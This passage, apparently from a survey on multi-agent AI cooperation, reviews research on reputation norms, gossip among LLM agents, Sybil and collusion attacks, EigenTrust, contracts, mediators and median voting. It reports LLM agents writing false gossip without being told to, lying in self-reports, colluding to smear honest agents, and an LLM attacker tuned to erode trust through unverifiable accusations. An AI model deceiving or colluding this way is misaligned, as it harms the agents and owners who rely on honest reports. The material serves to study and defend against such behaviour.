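The ranking of norms reversed when Pires and colleagues let opinions differ. A norm close to stern judging sustained the most cooperation when reputations were public, but almost none when they were private. A norm close to image scoring sustained only moderate cooperation but lost little when opinions were private, because observers who judge only the action don't need to agree about the recipient. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* proposes another remedy, using graded scores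 instead of labelling agents good or bad.

Language models can disagree even when they have the same facts. Pires and colleagues gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of someone helping or refusing to help another person and asked whether the first person deserved a good reputation. All but the small Llama 2 7B agreed about how to treat good recipients. When the recipient was bad, most models approved of helping but disagreed about refusing to help, which put them between image scoring and simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. For nearly all the models, judgements also varied with the gender and cultural background that people's names suggested, and even more with the situation.

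Larger and newer models generally came closer to the simple standing norm. But telling models to maximise cooperation moved them towards image scoring, so a designer can't rely on stating the goal. It's safer to put the exact norm in every agent's instructions and publish the resulting verdicts, so that agents don't have to work them out themselves.

Gossip can also bring opinions closer together. In *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026), reinforcement learners form opinions of one another from what they see and average them with their neighbours' opinions. In a prisoner's dilemma with 15 agents, the agents learned to defect when they had no reputations, but cooperated in about 95 percent of rounds when they did, however far the gossip reached. When ten agents harvested apples, reputation more than doubled their average harvest, which was highest when gossip reached everyone. But gossip that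 reached everyone also made harvests less equal, perhaps because an agent with a bad reputation was a target everywhere and had little chance to recover.

Wu and Silva added each agent's reputation to its reward, so agents gained directly from a good reputation. The experiment is good evidence about how far to spread opinions, but not about whether the system withstands liars, because all the gossip was honest and none of the agents was a planted defector.

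### Judging conduct in groups

In a public goods game, a player can't help its good partners without also helping the bad ones. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 128 norms for groups of three that kept payoffs above 90 percent of the maximum and remained stable even when contributions were multiplied by only 1.1. Under all of them, players contribute if both co-players are good, and a good player contributes nothing if exactly one co-player is bad.

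Such a strict rule works in the model because defectors earn less and die out. But if an owner keeps a defector running despite its low earnings, the defector can use the rule to stop cooperation in every group it joins. If 10 percent of the population is permanently bad, a player's co-players are all good 81 percent of the time in a random group of three, but only 53 percent of the time in a group of seven. A group that uses this rule should therefore be able to check reputations before it admits members.

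Twelve of the 128 norms also have a tipping point. If too few players have good reputations, the population slides into a state where almost everyone has a bad reputation and nobody contributes. Under these norms, players with bad reputations find it hard or impossible to recover when few others have good ones. Giving them a realistic way to recover prevents this collapse, as does making sure that observers don't mistake good conduct for bad much more often than the reverse.

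Wei and colleagues also asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge players in these groups. Both models mostly approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding, whatever the co-players' reputations, as in image scoring. When given hints that withholding can be justified, they accepted it more often if both co-players had bad reputations, but only in a minority of cases if just one did.

### Gossip among language-model agents

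Zhu and colleagues tested whether selfish LLM agents would use gossip to sustain cooperation. Their system, ALIGN (short for Agentic Linguistic Gossip Network), works as follows in the donation game:

1. The program pairs two agents, and the donor decides whether to donate.
2. The recipient is the only witness. It chooses one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism, and writes a public message about the donor.
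3. The message goes into a permanent log that every agent can read.
4. Donors read the log and their own past experience before they decide, and both agents write notes on how to do better.

The prompts told agents to maximise their own long-term payoff in a game that would continue indefinitely, with a cost of 1, a benefit of 5 and a discount factor of 0.99. Nine copies of a model played 36 rounds, in which every pair met once and each agent was the donor four times. The table shows the percentage of rounds in which donors donated, averaged over five runs with different random seeds. In the last two columns, recipients could send only a 1 or a 0 instead of a message.

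| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip plus donors' own reports | 1 or 0, with agreed meanings | 1 or 0, without agreed meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 82 |
| GPT-4o mini | 36 | 99 | 92 | 100 | 99 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 94 | 99 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0 | 94 | 73 | 100 | 87 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 | 15 | 81 | 10 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0 | 73 | 22 | 56 | 3 |
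| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 69 | 0 | 36 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 71 | 47 | 26 |

Gossip greatly increased cooperation in all eight models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen3-235B and Kimi-K2 did worst, and their results varied widely between runs. Five runs are too few to rank the weaker models reliably, and small changes reordered them. Without the main prompts' explanation of how to reason about equilibria, Gemini's cooperation rate rose from 60 to 91 percent, while Llama's fell from 94 to 58 and Kimi's from 73 to 46. In a related game where both agents chose at once, Gemini cooperated 23 percent of the time and Llama 17 percent, even with gossip.

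A model can cooperate often without responding to reputation. When Zhu and colleagues lowered the discount factor to 0.1, so that donating was no longer in an agent's interest, the reasoning version of DeepSeek stopped donating, but GPT-4o mini still donated every time. *SODE* likewise found that reasoning models adjusted their cooperation to a partner's reputation more than other models did. An agent that donates regardless helps sustain cooperation among honest agents, but a defector can exploit it.

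The results for 1s and 0s show the value of a shared code. Without agreed meanings, o4-mini's cooperation fell to 20 percent, because donors saw no reason to expect that a good signal would bring them help later. Once all agents knew that 1 meant approval, four models cooperated at least 99 percent of the time. For these four, the agreed code worked as well as written gossip, and a short code is easier to check. Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that simple signals can't fully replace written gossip is true for the other four models.

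Letting donors report on themselves did much more harm. Qwen agents never donated in that version, and admitted this only 36 percent of the time. Some models also published false reports as witnesses, without anyone telling them to. A Gemini agent praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had just refused, and a Qwen agent condemned a donor that had donated. If the platform can record whether a payment took place, agents don't have to rely on witnesses for it.

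### Persistent defectors and false gossip

Zhu and colleagues then added an agent that always defected and never gossiped. As reports of its refusals accumulated, the others became less willing to donate to it. This is the most relevant result for a lone bad actor, whether selfish, malicious or broken. Such an agent gets some help from agents that don't yet know its record, then less and less.

In a harder test, two colluders always defected, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the colluders still earned less on average than the ordinary agents. These agents compared the gossip with their own experience and discounted criticism that didn't match it.

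Honest agents could earn more than the colluders, though, and still earn much less than they would have without the attack. The group was also small. An honest agent made four donations in a run, so at most two of the reports on it could come from colluding recipients. In a larger population, twenty colluders could outnumber the honest witnesses to an agent's conduct. Even without collusion, a harsh message shouldn't be enough to ostracise an agent, because cooperators usually far outnumber bad actors and many accusations will be false.

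Zhu and colleagues also tested a market with six sellers and six buyers, where sellers could save money by supplying poor quality. Public reviews can deter this only if sellers respond to the prospect of losing customers. Reviews raised the share of high-quality goods from 11 to 99 percent among agents running the reasoning version of DeepSeek, but only from 0 to 13 percent among GPT-4o mini agents.

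### Earlier experiments

Vallinder and Hughes ran one of the first tests of indirect reciprocity among LLM agents. Twelve agents played a version of the donation game in which donors chose how much to give and recipients received double. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This continued for ten generations.

Over the generations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous on average, GPT-4o agents became less generous, and Gemini 1.5 Flash agents changed little. Even with Claude, cooperation failed in two of five runs. First-generation agents gave an average of 44 and 47 percent of their resources in those runs, compared with 50 to 54 percent in the three that succeeded. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that there is a threshold of initial generosity below which cooperation fails. Five runs are limited evidence,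 but they suggest that a few stingy agents at the start could do lasting damage to cooperation.

Donors could see what the recipient had last given, what that agent's recipient had given before that, and the same for one agent further back. When donors saw only what the recipient had last given, cooperation grew less with Claude and not at all with Gemini. This fits the argument for standing, because donors need to know whom an agent refused before they can judge the refusal.

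In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025), 20 GPT-4o mini agents could also choose their partners. Some started out selfish and others public-spirited. After each meeting, an agent wrote a short assessment of its partner with a score from −1 to 1, then decided whether to stay connected. In a prisoner's dilemma, agents cooperated 93 percent of the time with this system, which also included gossip, and 9 percent without it. Removing only the gossip reduced cooperation to 90 percent, while removing only the reputations reduced it to 46 percent.

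Gossip mattered far less here than in ALIGN, probably because agents could meet the same partners again and remember how they had behaved. In ALIGN no pair met twice, so gossip was an agent's only information about its next partner. Ren and colleagues also found that about 90 percent of the gossip in one scenario was positive. If agents rarely report bad conduct, their group will be slow to notice a defector. ALIGN requires a report after every interaction, which keeps agents from staying silent but doesn't stop them from giving false praise.

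### Escaping a bad reputation with a new name

All these experiments gave each agent one permanent name. On an open network, a defector with a bad reputation can return under a new name. If newcomers start in good standing, an agent could keep refusing to donate and still receive help by changing its name each time, so reputation would no longer deter defection. Sugaya and Wolitzky's theorem shows that large populations can sustain little cooperation when players are anonymous, and agents that can change names freely are close to anonymous.

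Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting worse treatment until they have built up a record. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where players can freely take new names and occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium sustains significantly more cooperation than this one. Honest newcomers have to accept the worse treatment too, because nobody can distinguish them from defectors returning under new names.

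A small penalty for taking a new identity can be enough to deter agents from refusing to help and then changing names. In the donation game with a cost of 1, a benefit of 5 and a discount factor of 0.99, a donor saves 1 by refusing. If it then has to buy a new name to receive help in the next round, a fee slightly above 1 cancels the saving. Refusing to help about a fifth of newcomers has the same effect, since a newcomer then loses an average of 1 point. But each refusal wastes the benefit of a donation, whereas the group can share out a fee.

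A fee of this size deters only an agent that compares cheating with cooperating. A malicious agent could still pay about 1 for a new name, collect 5 and repeat. The fee would have to exceed 5 to make that unprofitable, and even then an attacker with a large budget could continue for a while.

### One operator behind many names

An operator can also use many names at once. John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) examined systems that assume most participants are honest. That assumption fails if one operator can create any number of participants. In a majority vote, five honest agents can outvote four bad ones, but an operator that registers six accounts controls every decision. A limit such as "any two of the seven" is therefore meaningless unless the group knows who controls each one.

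Douceur proved that without a central authority to vouch for identities, an attacker can always pose as many members except under unrealistic conditions. A group could make every account solve a computing problem at the same moment, but an attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest permitted member could still run 50 accounts. If the tests take place at different times, the attacker can use the same machines to pass them for one account after another. Letting existing members vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem either. If two members' support is enough to admit a newcomer, two fake members can admit as many more as they like.

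Software agents make the attack easier because an operator can copy one that already works. The copies can praise each other and report the same lie, so many witnesses seem to agree.

### Calculating trust from trusted members

EigenTrust, which Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina designed for file-sharing networks in 2003, gives more weight to the opinions of agents that are themselves trusted. Each agent divides one unit of trust among the others in proportion to its good experiences with them. The system then repeatedly updates every agent's score:

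new score of j = (1 − a) × Σ (score of i × i's trust in j) + a × p_j

The sum runs over all agents i. The designer chooses some members to trust in advance, and p_j is agent j's share of that initial trust. The weight given to the initial trust is a.

Suppose A and B are honest, while X and Y collude. A gives 0.8 of its trust to B and 0.2 to X, which has treated A well a few times. B gives all its trust to A, and X and Y give all theirs to each other. With no pre-trusted members and a starting score of 0.25 each, the first update gives A 0.25, B 0.20, X 0.30 and Y 0.25. In every later round, A passes a fifth of its score to X and the colluders pass nothing back, so X and Y eventually hold the entire score. The table shows the final scores when a is 0 (no pre-trusted member) or 0.2.

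| Pre-trusted member | A | B | X and Y together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| A | 41% | 26% | 33% |
| X | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Pre-trusting A limits the colluders because a fifth of all trust returns to A in every round. Their combined score stays at 33 percent however many accounts they create, as long as honest agents don't trust the new ones. If A stopped trusting X, both colluders' scores would fall to 0.

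The weakness is the choice of pre-trusted members. If the designer chooses X by mistake, or an attacker takes over A, the calculation favours the attacker. Honest newcomers also start with a score of 0, because nobody has dealt with them yet. In their simulations, Kamvar and colleagues therefore had agents choose a zero-score partner 10 percent of the time. Those trials are another form of newcomers' dues, and they give returning defectors an occasional chance to cheat.

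### What to ask of newcomers

A group can make new names costly in several ways, with different drawbacks for honest newcomers.

| Requirement | Cost to an honest newcomer | Cost to privacy |
|---|---|---|
| A trial period with less help | Lost benefits, which nobody else gains | None |
| An entry fee | The fee, which may be too much for a brief visit | Low, unless the payment reveals the owner |
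| A refundable deposit | Money tied up, and its loss after a false accusation | Low, unless the payment reveals the owner |
| A verified identifier | Time, paperwork and possible exclusion | High, unless the issuer keeps the owner's name secret |

Friedman and Resnick point out that fees keep out people who would gain little from joining. AI agents may be in that position if they need a partner for only one transaction. A deposit costs an honest agent less than a fee if the agent gets it back, but like a fine, it has to be larger if the group can prove only some violations. Neither a fee nor a deposit stops a rich attacker from buying a majority of the accounts.

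A verified identifier can limit each person or company to one membership, regardless of wealth. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes tools for binding agents to the legal identities of the people or organisations responsible for them. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) extends the protocols that websites already use for logins, so that an agent would carry credentials showing which user it acts for and what that user has authorised it to do. In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST published a concept paper on applying existing identity and authorisation standards to AI agents.

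These proposals are mainly about accountability and permission, so a group would still need its own rule about how many agents each owner may enter. An owner might have good reasons to run a hundred agents. The group could allow this but give those agents a single vote and a shared reputation, so that a defection by any of them counts against them all. Sharing a reputation would also give owners a reason to repair faulty agents.

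ERC-8004, a 2025 proposal for the Ethereum blockchain, is more open. Anyone can register an agent, and clients can leave public feedback on it. Registration costs little and doesn't require a legal name, which is good for newcomers and for privacy. But according to the proposal, fake accounts can inflate an agent's reputation, and users have to decide whose feedback to trust. A calculation like EigenTrust could help them, though its results would again depend on its starting points.

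Identities can in principle be both permanent and private. Friedman and Resnick described a cryptographic method that lets an authority give each person exactly one pseudonym per community without learning which one it is. An agent that defects then can't get a second name in that community, and its partners never learn who owns it. A 2024 proposal for "personhood credentials" uses a similar idea to let people prove online that they are real without revealing who they are. The authority still has to check that nobody applies twice. A person who loses a good name through a false accusation also can't start again, so the community needs a way to appeal or to earn back trust.

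A trusted agent's behaviour can change while its name stays the same, because its owner can replace the model behind it, sell the account or lose control of it to an attacker. A group can require owners to announce such changes and put the agent back on probation, with low limits on what it can take, until it builds a new record. A malicious owner won't announce anything, so the limits on every agent have to be low enough for the group to survive a sudden defection by one of its most trusted members.

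## Using contracts and mediators

Reputation and sanctions respond to a defection after it happens. A group can also change the game before anyone acts, so that members no longer gain by defecting. A contract does this by making payments between members depend on what each one does. A mediator is a third party that acts for anyone who delegates to it, following a published plan that depends on who has delegated.

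### A contract for the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two players, A and B, get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Before they play, A and B sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays *t* to the other. If both defect, the payments cancel out.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | *t*, 3 − *t* |
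| A defects | 3 − *t*, *t* | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − *t* by defecting. If B defects, A gets *t* by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is better in both cases when *t* is above 1. Both players have a reason to sign, since each gets 2 with the contract and 1 without it.

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, use a transfer of 1.5 in an equivalent game. Under their definition, a contract's transfers always add up to zero, any player can veto the contract, and those who sign it can still choose any action. Such a contract destroys no payoff, unlike the punishment tokens described earlier, and players lose nothing while everyone cooperates. A larger transfer also protects the victim of a defection. At *t* = 2, a cooperator gets 2 even if its partner defects.

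The player that proposes the contract may take most of the benefit. It could add a signing fee of just under 1, and the other player would still do slightly better by signing than refusing. In Christoffersen and colleagues' analysis, the proposer takes the entire gain. The researchers suggest limiting the size of transfers where fairness matters, though this may rule out some contracts the group needs for full cooperation.

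### A mediator for the same game

A mediator can achieve cooperation without payments. Suppose it will cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and defect for a player that delegates alone. The table shows what A gets.

| | B delegates | B cooperates on its own | B defects on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| A delegates | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| A cooperates on its own | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A defects on its own | 1 | 3 | 1 |

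Delegating never earns A less than defecting, and it earns A more when B delegates too. This depends on what the mediator does when only one player delegates. If the mediator always cooperated, and A delegated while B stayed out and defected, A would get 0 and B would get 3.

### How the mechanisms compare

*CoopEval*, published in 2026, compares contracts and mediation with repeated play and reputation. It uses four social dilemmas:

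- The prisoner's dilemma has the payoffs above.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower price, but the seller that named it gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less, so each wants to undercut the other.
- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, which decides at the same time whether to share the returns.
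- In the public goods game, three players each keep or contribute 1 point, and the multiplier is 1.5.

The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points. They ran every combination of models three times, except under reputation, where partners changed at random each round. For contracts and mediation, every player proposed a design and the group chose one by approval voting. A contract took effect only if everyone then signed it.

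The table shows what share of the possible gain from cooperation players achieved. Zero is the payoff when everyone defects, and 100 percent is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after 1,000 steps of simulated selection, in which models that scored well became more common.

| Mechanism | All four games | Public goods game | All four games after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
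| None | 7% | 3% | 2% |
| Reputation, including the history of past partners | 23% | 10% | – |
| Reputation, current partner's history only | 32% | 17% | – |
| Repetition with the same partners | 59% | 33% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 47% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 88% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. Contracts did best on average, but in the trust game repetition achieved 89 percent of the possible gain, compared with 81 percent for mediation and 78 percent for contracts. Contracts had their clearest advantage in the public goods game, the only one with more than two players.

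Cooperation fell sharply when partners changed. With the reputation mechanism, models even cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history. The researchers suggest that free riders may escape punishment more easily when partners keep changing, and that a few free riders could undermine cooperation for everyone.

Without a mechanism, selection made outcomes worse because it removed GPT-4o, which other models exploited. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection removed the models that used the mechanism badly, and the rest cooperated almost fully. Like the invasion test described earlier, this is evidence about self-interested agents but not about malicious ones.

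### What the theorem guarantees

*CoopEval* also proves that if every player in a one-shot game prefers an outcome to a Nash equilibrium, such as universal defection, then mediation and contracts can each sustain the better outcome in a subgame perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no player could gain by changing its own plan at any point in the game. Repetition and the fuller form of reputation can also sustain the better outcome if another round is likely enough.

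In the proof for contracts, the contract gives each player that cooperates a large payment from every other player. If all cooperate, the payments cancel out, and a player that defects pays without collecting anything. In the proof for mediation, the mediator cooperates if everyone delegates to it and otherwise plays the original equilibrium.

The theorem shows that cooperation is possible but doesn't guarantee it. Everyone refusing to sign and then defecting is still an equilibrium, because one player's signature changes nothing if another player refuses. Christoffersen and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion for games where only one agent can propose a contract: every subgame perfect equilibrium gives the highest possible total payoff. This conclusion assumes that players don't refuse merely because they expect others to refuse.

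The theorem also covers only one deviator at a time. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a stricter equilibrium, introduced by Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz, that withstands deviations by groups of agents. This equilibrium is hard to find by reinforcement learning because there are so many possible groups.

### What one malicious player can do

*CoopEval* included no deliberately harmful agents, but some of its agents made mistakes that a harmful agent could make on purpose. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B both often failed to delegate to the mediator, which the researchers say is why mediation did worse than contracts before selection. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was its best choice, then picked at random to "stay unpredictable".

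In the three-player public goods game, everyone gets 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. Suppose a contract makes anyone who withholds pay a fixed amount, which the other two share equally. If one player signs and then withholds, the payoffs are as follows.

| Payment for withholding | The player that withholds gets | Each contributor gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
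| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

A payment of 0.4 doesn't deter even a selfish player, since withholding still earns more than 1.5. A payment of 0.6 does, but a malicious player can give up 0.1 to make the others lose 0.4 in total. A payment of 1.0 equals the harm, so a contributor loses nothing and still gets 1.5 even if both of the others withhold. The same payment protects the group from a faulty agent, as long as that agent can pay.

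In the seven-player game used earlier, the payment would have to be 27.4 tokens, which is what the other players lose in total when one player withholds all 20 of its tokens. Setting payments by the harm done is better than setting them just high enough to deter selfish players, because even an agent that strongly wants to hurt others then gains nothing by signing the contract and defecting.

But a malicious player can refuse to sign. If the other two then stop contributing, everyone gets 1. By refusing, the malicious player loses 0.5 and the others lose 1 in total, so refusing is worthwhile for a player that values the others' losses more than half as much as its own gains. No payment in the contract can prevent this, because the contract never takes effect.

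A malicious player could also propose a bad contract, such as one that makes each contributor give half a point to each of the other two players. If the others signed and contributed, they would get 0.5 each, and the malicious player would get 3 by withholding. They can avoid this by refusing to sign, but LLM agents don't always protect themselves. In *CoopEval*'s public goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85, less than the 1 it would have got if nobody had contributed, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78. Claude's result varied widely between the three repetitions, so it shows that a contract can hurt a signer, but not how often this happens.

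Mediation has a similar weakness. If the mediator contributes only when all three players delegate, one malicious player can reduce everyone's payoff to 1 by staying out, though it can't push the delegators any lower. A mediator that also contributes for two delegators is worse, because the player that stays out gets 2 while the delegators still get 1 each. Players should therefore check what a plan does for every possible number of delegators before approving it.

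In larger groups, requiring everyone to take part prevents free riding but lets a single malicious agent block cooperation. If a mediator in the seven-player game contributes only when all seven delegate, one malicious agent can reduce the others from 32 tokens to 20 by staying out. If six delegators are enough, they get 27.4 each when one agent stays out, but that agent gets 47.4 instead of 32, so a selfish agent also has a reason to stay out. A contract that needs only six signatures has the same problem. The group can avoid it if it can exclude anyone who doesn't take part from the shared pool.

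A mediator that punishes agents for staying out may also hurt those who delegate. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) illustrates this with agents booking restaurants. A punishing mediator sends every delegating agent to the restaurant that the outsider chose, crowding it for all of them. The paper instead proposes a Pareto mediator, which makes only changes that leave no delegating agent worse off. This is safer for delegating agents but gives outsiders less reason to join.

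### A market with planted defectors

Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, deliberately added bad actors to a market of AI agents. Eighteen DeepSeek-V3 agents traded three goods for 200 rounds. Each agent could make only one of the goods and needed the other two, and an agent that received an offer could take the goods without delivering its own. From round 51, the researchers added programmed agents that always defected, until these made up 16 of the 34 agents.

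Honest agents earned an average total of 1,556 points with mediation, compared with 1,209 when they could only talk. If both sides of a trade delegated to the mediator, neither could take the other's goods and give nothing in return. Letting agents drop trading partners and find new ones came second, at 1,352. Letting them pay to punish others came last, at 685.

Agents earned only 1,130 with contracts, less than with talk alone. They completed 2,717 trades with contracts and 12,563 without any mechanism. They rejected or ignored about 30 percent of proposed contracts and broke 21 percent of the signed contracts that came due. Agreeing on a contract also took several steps, while delegating took one. *CoopEval*'s contracts changed the payoffs of a single simple game, so its high score for contracts may not carry over to markets where agents have to agree on new terms for every trade.

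Ng and Shen then replaced the programmed defectors with LLM agents and refined their instructions over six versions to find a stronger attack. The strongest version reduced honest agents' earnings under mediation by 13.3 percent. The attackers cited real trades and added accusations that nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best prices for someone else. In rounds 51 to 100, trades between honest agents fell from 1,912 to 1,367. Mediation couldn't prevent this because it only guarantees that trades go through as agreed, and agents can still refuse to trade.

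Ng and Shen ran each condition only once. The first version of the attack raised honest agents' earnings by 14 percent, about as much as the best version reduced them. Ng and Shen suggest that the first attackers provided extra trading opportunities, but much of either change could also be chance. The large gap between mediation and punishment is more convincing than the exact size of the attack's effect.

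### What these devices need

A contract can charge the right agent only if someone can verify what each agent did. Christoffersen and colleagues show that observing the outcome is enough if it reveals who deviated. In a fishery, for example, the remaining stock doesn't reveal who overfished.

Vague contract terms can undermine cooperation even when the agents' actions are visible. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of LLM agents cross a board of coloured squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each square. Each agent started with chips of mostly one colour, so on some boards neither could finish without the other's help. On those boards, both agents finished 61 percent of the time without a contract and 79 percent with a contract that a program carried out automatically. When a judge model instead read the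 negotiation and decided what the agents had agreed, both finished only 46 percent of the time.

The judge was usually accurate, but agents with natural-language contracts made fewer of the extra trades they still needed, often because they thought the contract already covered them. Each model played only against a copy of itself, and none had instructions to cause harm. A malicious agent could also exploit vague wording by agreeing to terms it planned to dispute later.

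Even when everyone knows who defected, it may be impossible to collect the payment, because the defector has spent its money or its owner is out of reach. Members can avoid this by putting down deposits before they start, large enough to cover the harm they could do. Theoretical work often assumes enforcement. *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (2026), for instance, assumes a mediator that makes payments and recommended actions binding "through legal enforcement".

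The main objection to contracts and mediators is that a group that couldn't trust its members now has to trust whoever holds the deposits or runs the mediator. Baltaji and Varshney's experiment with leaders who could fine others shows how this can go wrong. When GPT-5.6 Luna members offered the leader money and escaped punishment, they offered money again while contributing nothing in 75 to 83 percent of cases, depending on the leader's instructions. When leaders declined the money, members contributed more in the next round.

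One reply is that a bribe can't change what a mediator with a fixed, published plan does, but it can change the fines a leader chooses. This helps only if members can check that the program acting for them is the one they approved, and that nobody can change it during the game.

Another reply is that agents may be able to replace the mediator by exchanging messages. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007) shows that this is possible if the number of agents is greater than 3*k* + 3*t*, where *k* is the number of self-interested deviators and *t* the number of possibly malicious ones. With one of each, seven agents are enough. The survey *Computer Science and Game Theory* reports that, with cryptography, the number only has to exceed *k* + 3*t* if a very small gain from deviating is acceptable, so five agents are enough in the same example. Three agents can't generally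 replace a mediator if one of them may be malicious.

These results offer limited help with social dilemmas because they show how to replace a mediator that collects information and recommends actions, not one that acts for the players. *CoopEval* points out that neither talk nor recommendations can resolve a social dilemma, because each player still does better by defecting. Resolving one still requires a mechanism that controls the deposits or the actions.

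The group can at least divide that control. If seven independent operators hold the deposits and any payment needs the approval of five, two corrupt operators can neither make a false payment nor block a valid one. But a company that secretly runs three of the seven could block any payment. Contracts and mediators could also sustain cooperation in a cartel as easily as in a fishery, but honest, independent operators can refuse to carry out an agreement that harms people outside the group.

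## Making group decisions that a minority cannot block or distort

One malicious member can block any group decision that requires everyone's consent, such as signing a contract, setting how much fish to catch, or expelling someone. A rule that gives weight to extreme proposals lets a single member distort the decision.

### Why the median resists extreme proposals

Suppose five agents share the 100-ton lake described earlier, where a catch of 10 tons each is sustainable. Each agent proposes how much every agent should catch, and the proposals are 10, 10, 10, 12 and 90 tons. If each agent caught the mean of 26.4 tons, the total would be 132 tons, more than the lake holds. The median, which is the middle proposal in order of size, is 10 tons. If the group used the median, it would catch 50 tons and the lake would refill.

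The last agent can push the mean as high as it likes, because each ton it adds to its proposal adds a fifth of a ton to the mean. Raising its proposal doesn't move the median, which would still be 10 even if the agent proposed 9,000 tons.

A minority of bad actors can move the median, but only within the range of the honest proposals. If three honest agents propose 6, 10 and 14 tons and two bad actors propose 90, the median is 14, so the five agents catch 14 tons each, or 70 in total. Agreeing beforehand on how to estimate the sustainable catch would narrow the range of honest proposals. Three bad actors out of five could set the median, so the group also has to know that no single operator controls several votes.

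The median limits the influence of selfish, malicious and faulty agents alike, because it doesn't depend on why a proposal is extreme. But an agent that ignores the group's decision and catches 90 tons still empties the lake, so something has to enforce the decision, such as software that refuses catches above the limit.

### Binding votes among people

*Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) tested median voting with groups of five people. Each person could take up to 20 units from a pool of 100. If the group took 50 units or less, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, all later groups got nothing. After each group, there was an 80 percent chance of another.

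When people chose their own amounts, 68 percent took 10 units or fewer. Even so, only 4 of the 18 pools that continued to a second group had refilled, and none lasted until a fourth group. When everyone received the median of the five proposals, all 20 pools lasted until the game ended.

Much of the difference comes from how many cooperators a group needs. If 68 percent of people cooperate, a random group of five is all cooperators only 15 percent of the time, but it has at least three 81 percent of the time. People also became more cooperative under voting, with 88 percent proposing 10 units or fewer. That raises the chance of a cooperative majority to 99 percent. Hauser and colleagues suggest that voting reassured people who were willing to cooperate but afraid of being exploited, because everyone in a group got the same amount.

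To protect the pool, the vote had to bind all five members of a group. In another version, it bound only three, and the other two took what they liked. In simulations that drew on the participants' choices, 1.5 percent of those pools lasted for 15 groups, compared with 84 percent when the vote bound everyone. An AI agent whose owner never accepted the group's decisions is in the same position as the two unbound members.

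In *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous* (2023), Balmford, Marino and Hauser lowered the limit to 40 units and told some participants only that it was between 30 and 50. Among these participants, 84.6 percent of groups with a vote refilled the pool, compared with 23.1 percent of groups without one.

They also estimated how much of the benefit came from the counting rule alone by applying the median to choices people had made without a vote. With a known limit, this raised the share of simulated groups that refilled the pool from 19 to 33 percent, compared with 90 percent under real voting. With an uncertain limit, the share rose from 8 to 56 percent, compared with 78 percent. AI agents that don't become more cooperative when they vote would get only the benefit of the counting rule.

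A selfish majority would still vote to empty Hauser and colleagues' pool, because later groups bear the loss and have no vote. In the seven-player public goods game, by contrast, if the median vote sets a binding contribution for everyone, each player gets back 1.6 tokens for every token it gives, so even a selfish player does best by voting for the full 20. Only malicious or faulty players would vote for less, and it would take four of them to lower the median.

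### How many votes a decision should need

A group can't settle a proposal to expel someone by taking a middle value, so it has to decide how many votes the proposal needs to pass. Suppose two of seven members are bad actors that vote together.

| Votes needed | Can the two block a proposal that the other five support? | Honest votes they need to pass a harmful proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | No | 2 of 5 |
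| 5 | No | 3 of 5 |
| 6 | Yes | 4 of 5 |
| 7 | Yes | 5 of 5 |

Requiring five votes is best here because the bad actors then can't block what all the honest members want or pass anything that most honest members oppose.

Let n be the number of members, b the number of bad actors and q the number of votes needed to pass a proposal. To prevent blocking, q must be at most n − b. To ensure that a harmful proposal needs a majority of the honest members, q must be greater than (n + b)/2. Both conditions can hold only if n is greater than 3b. With two bad actors among six members, for example, q would have to be at most 4 and also more than 4.

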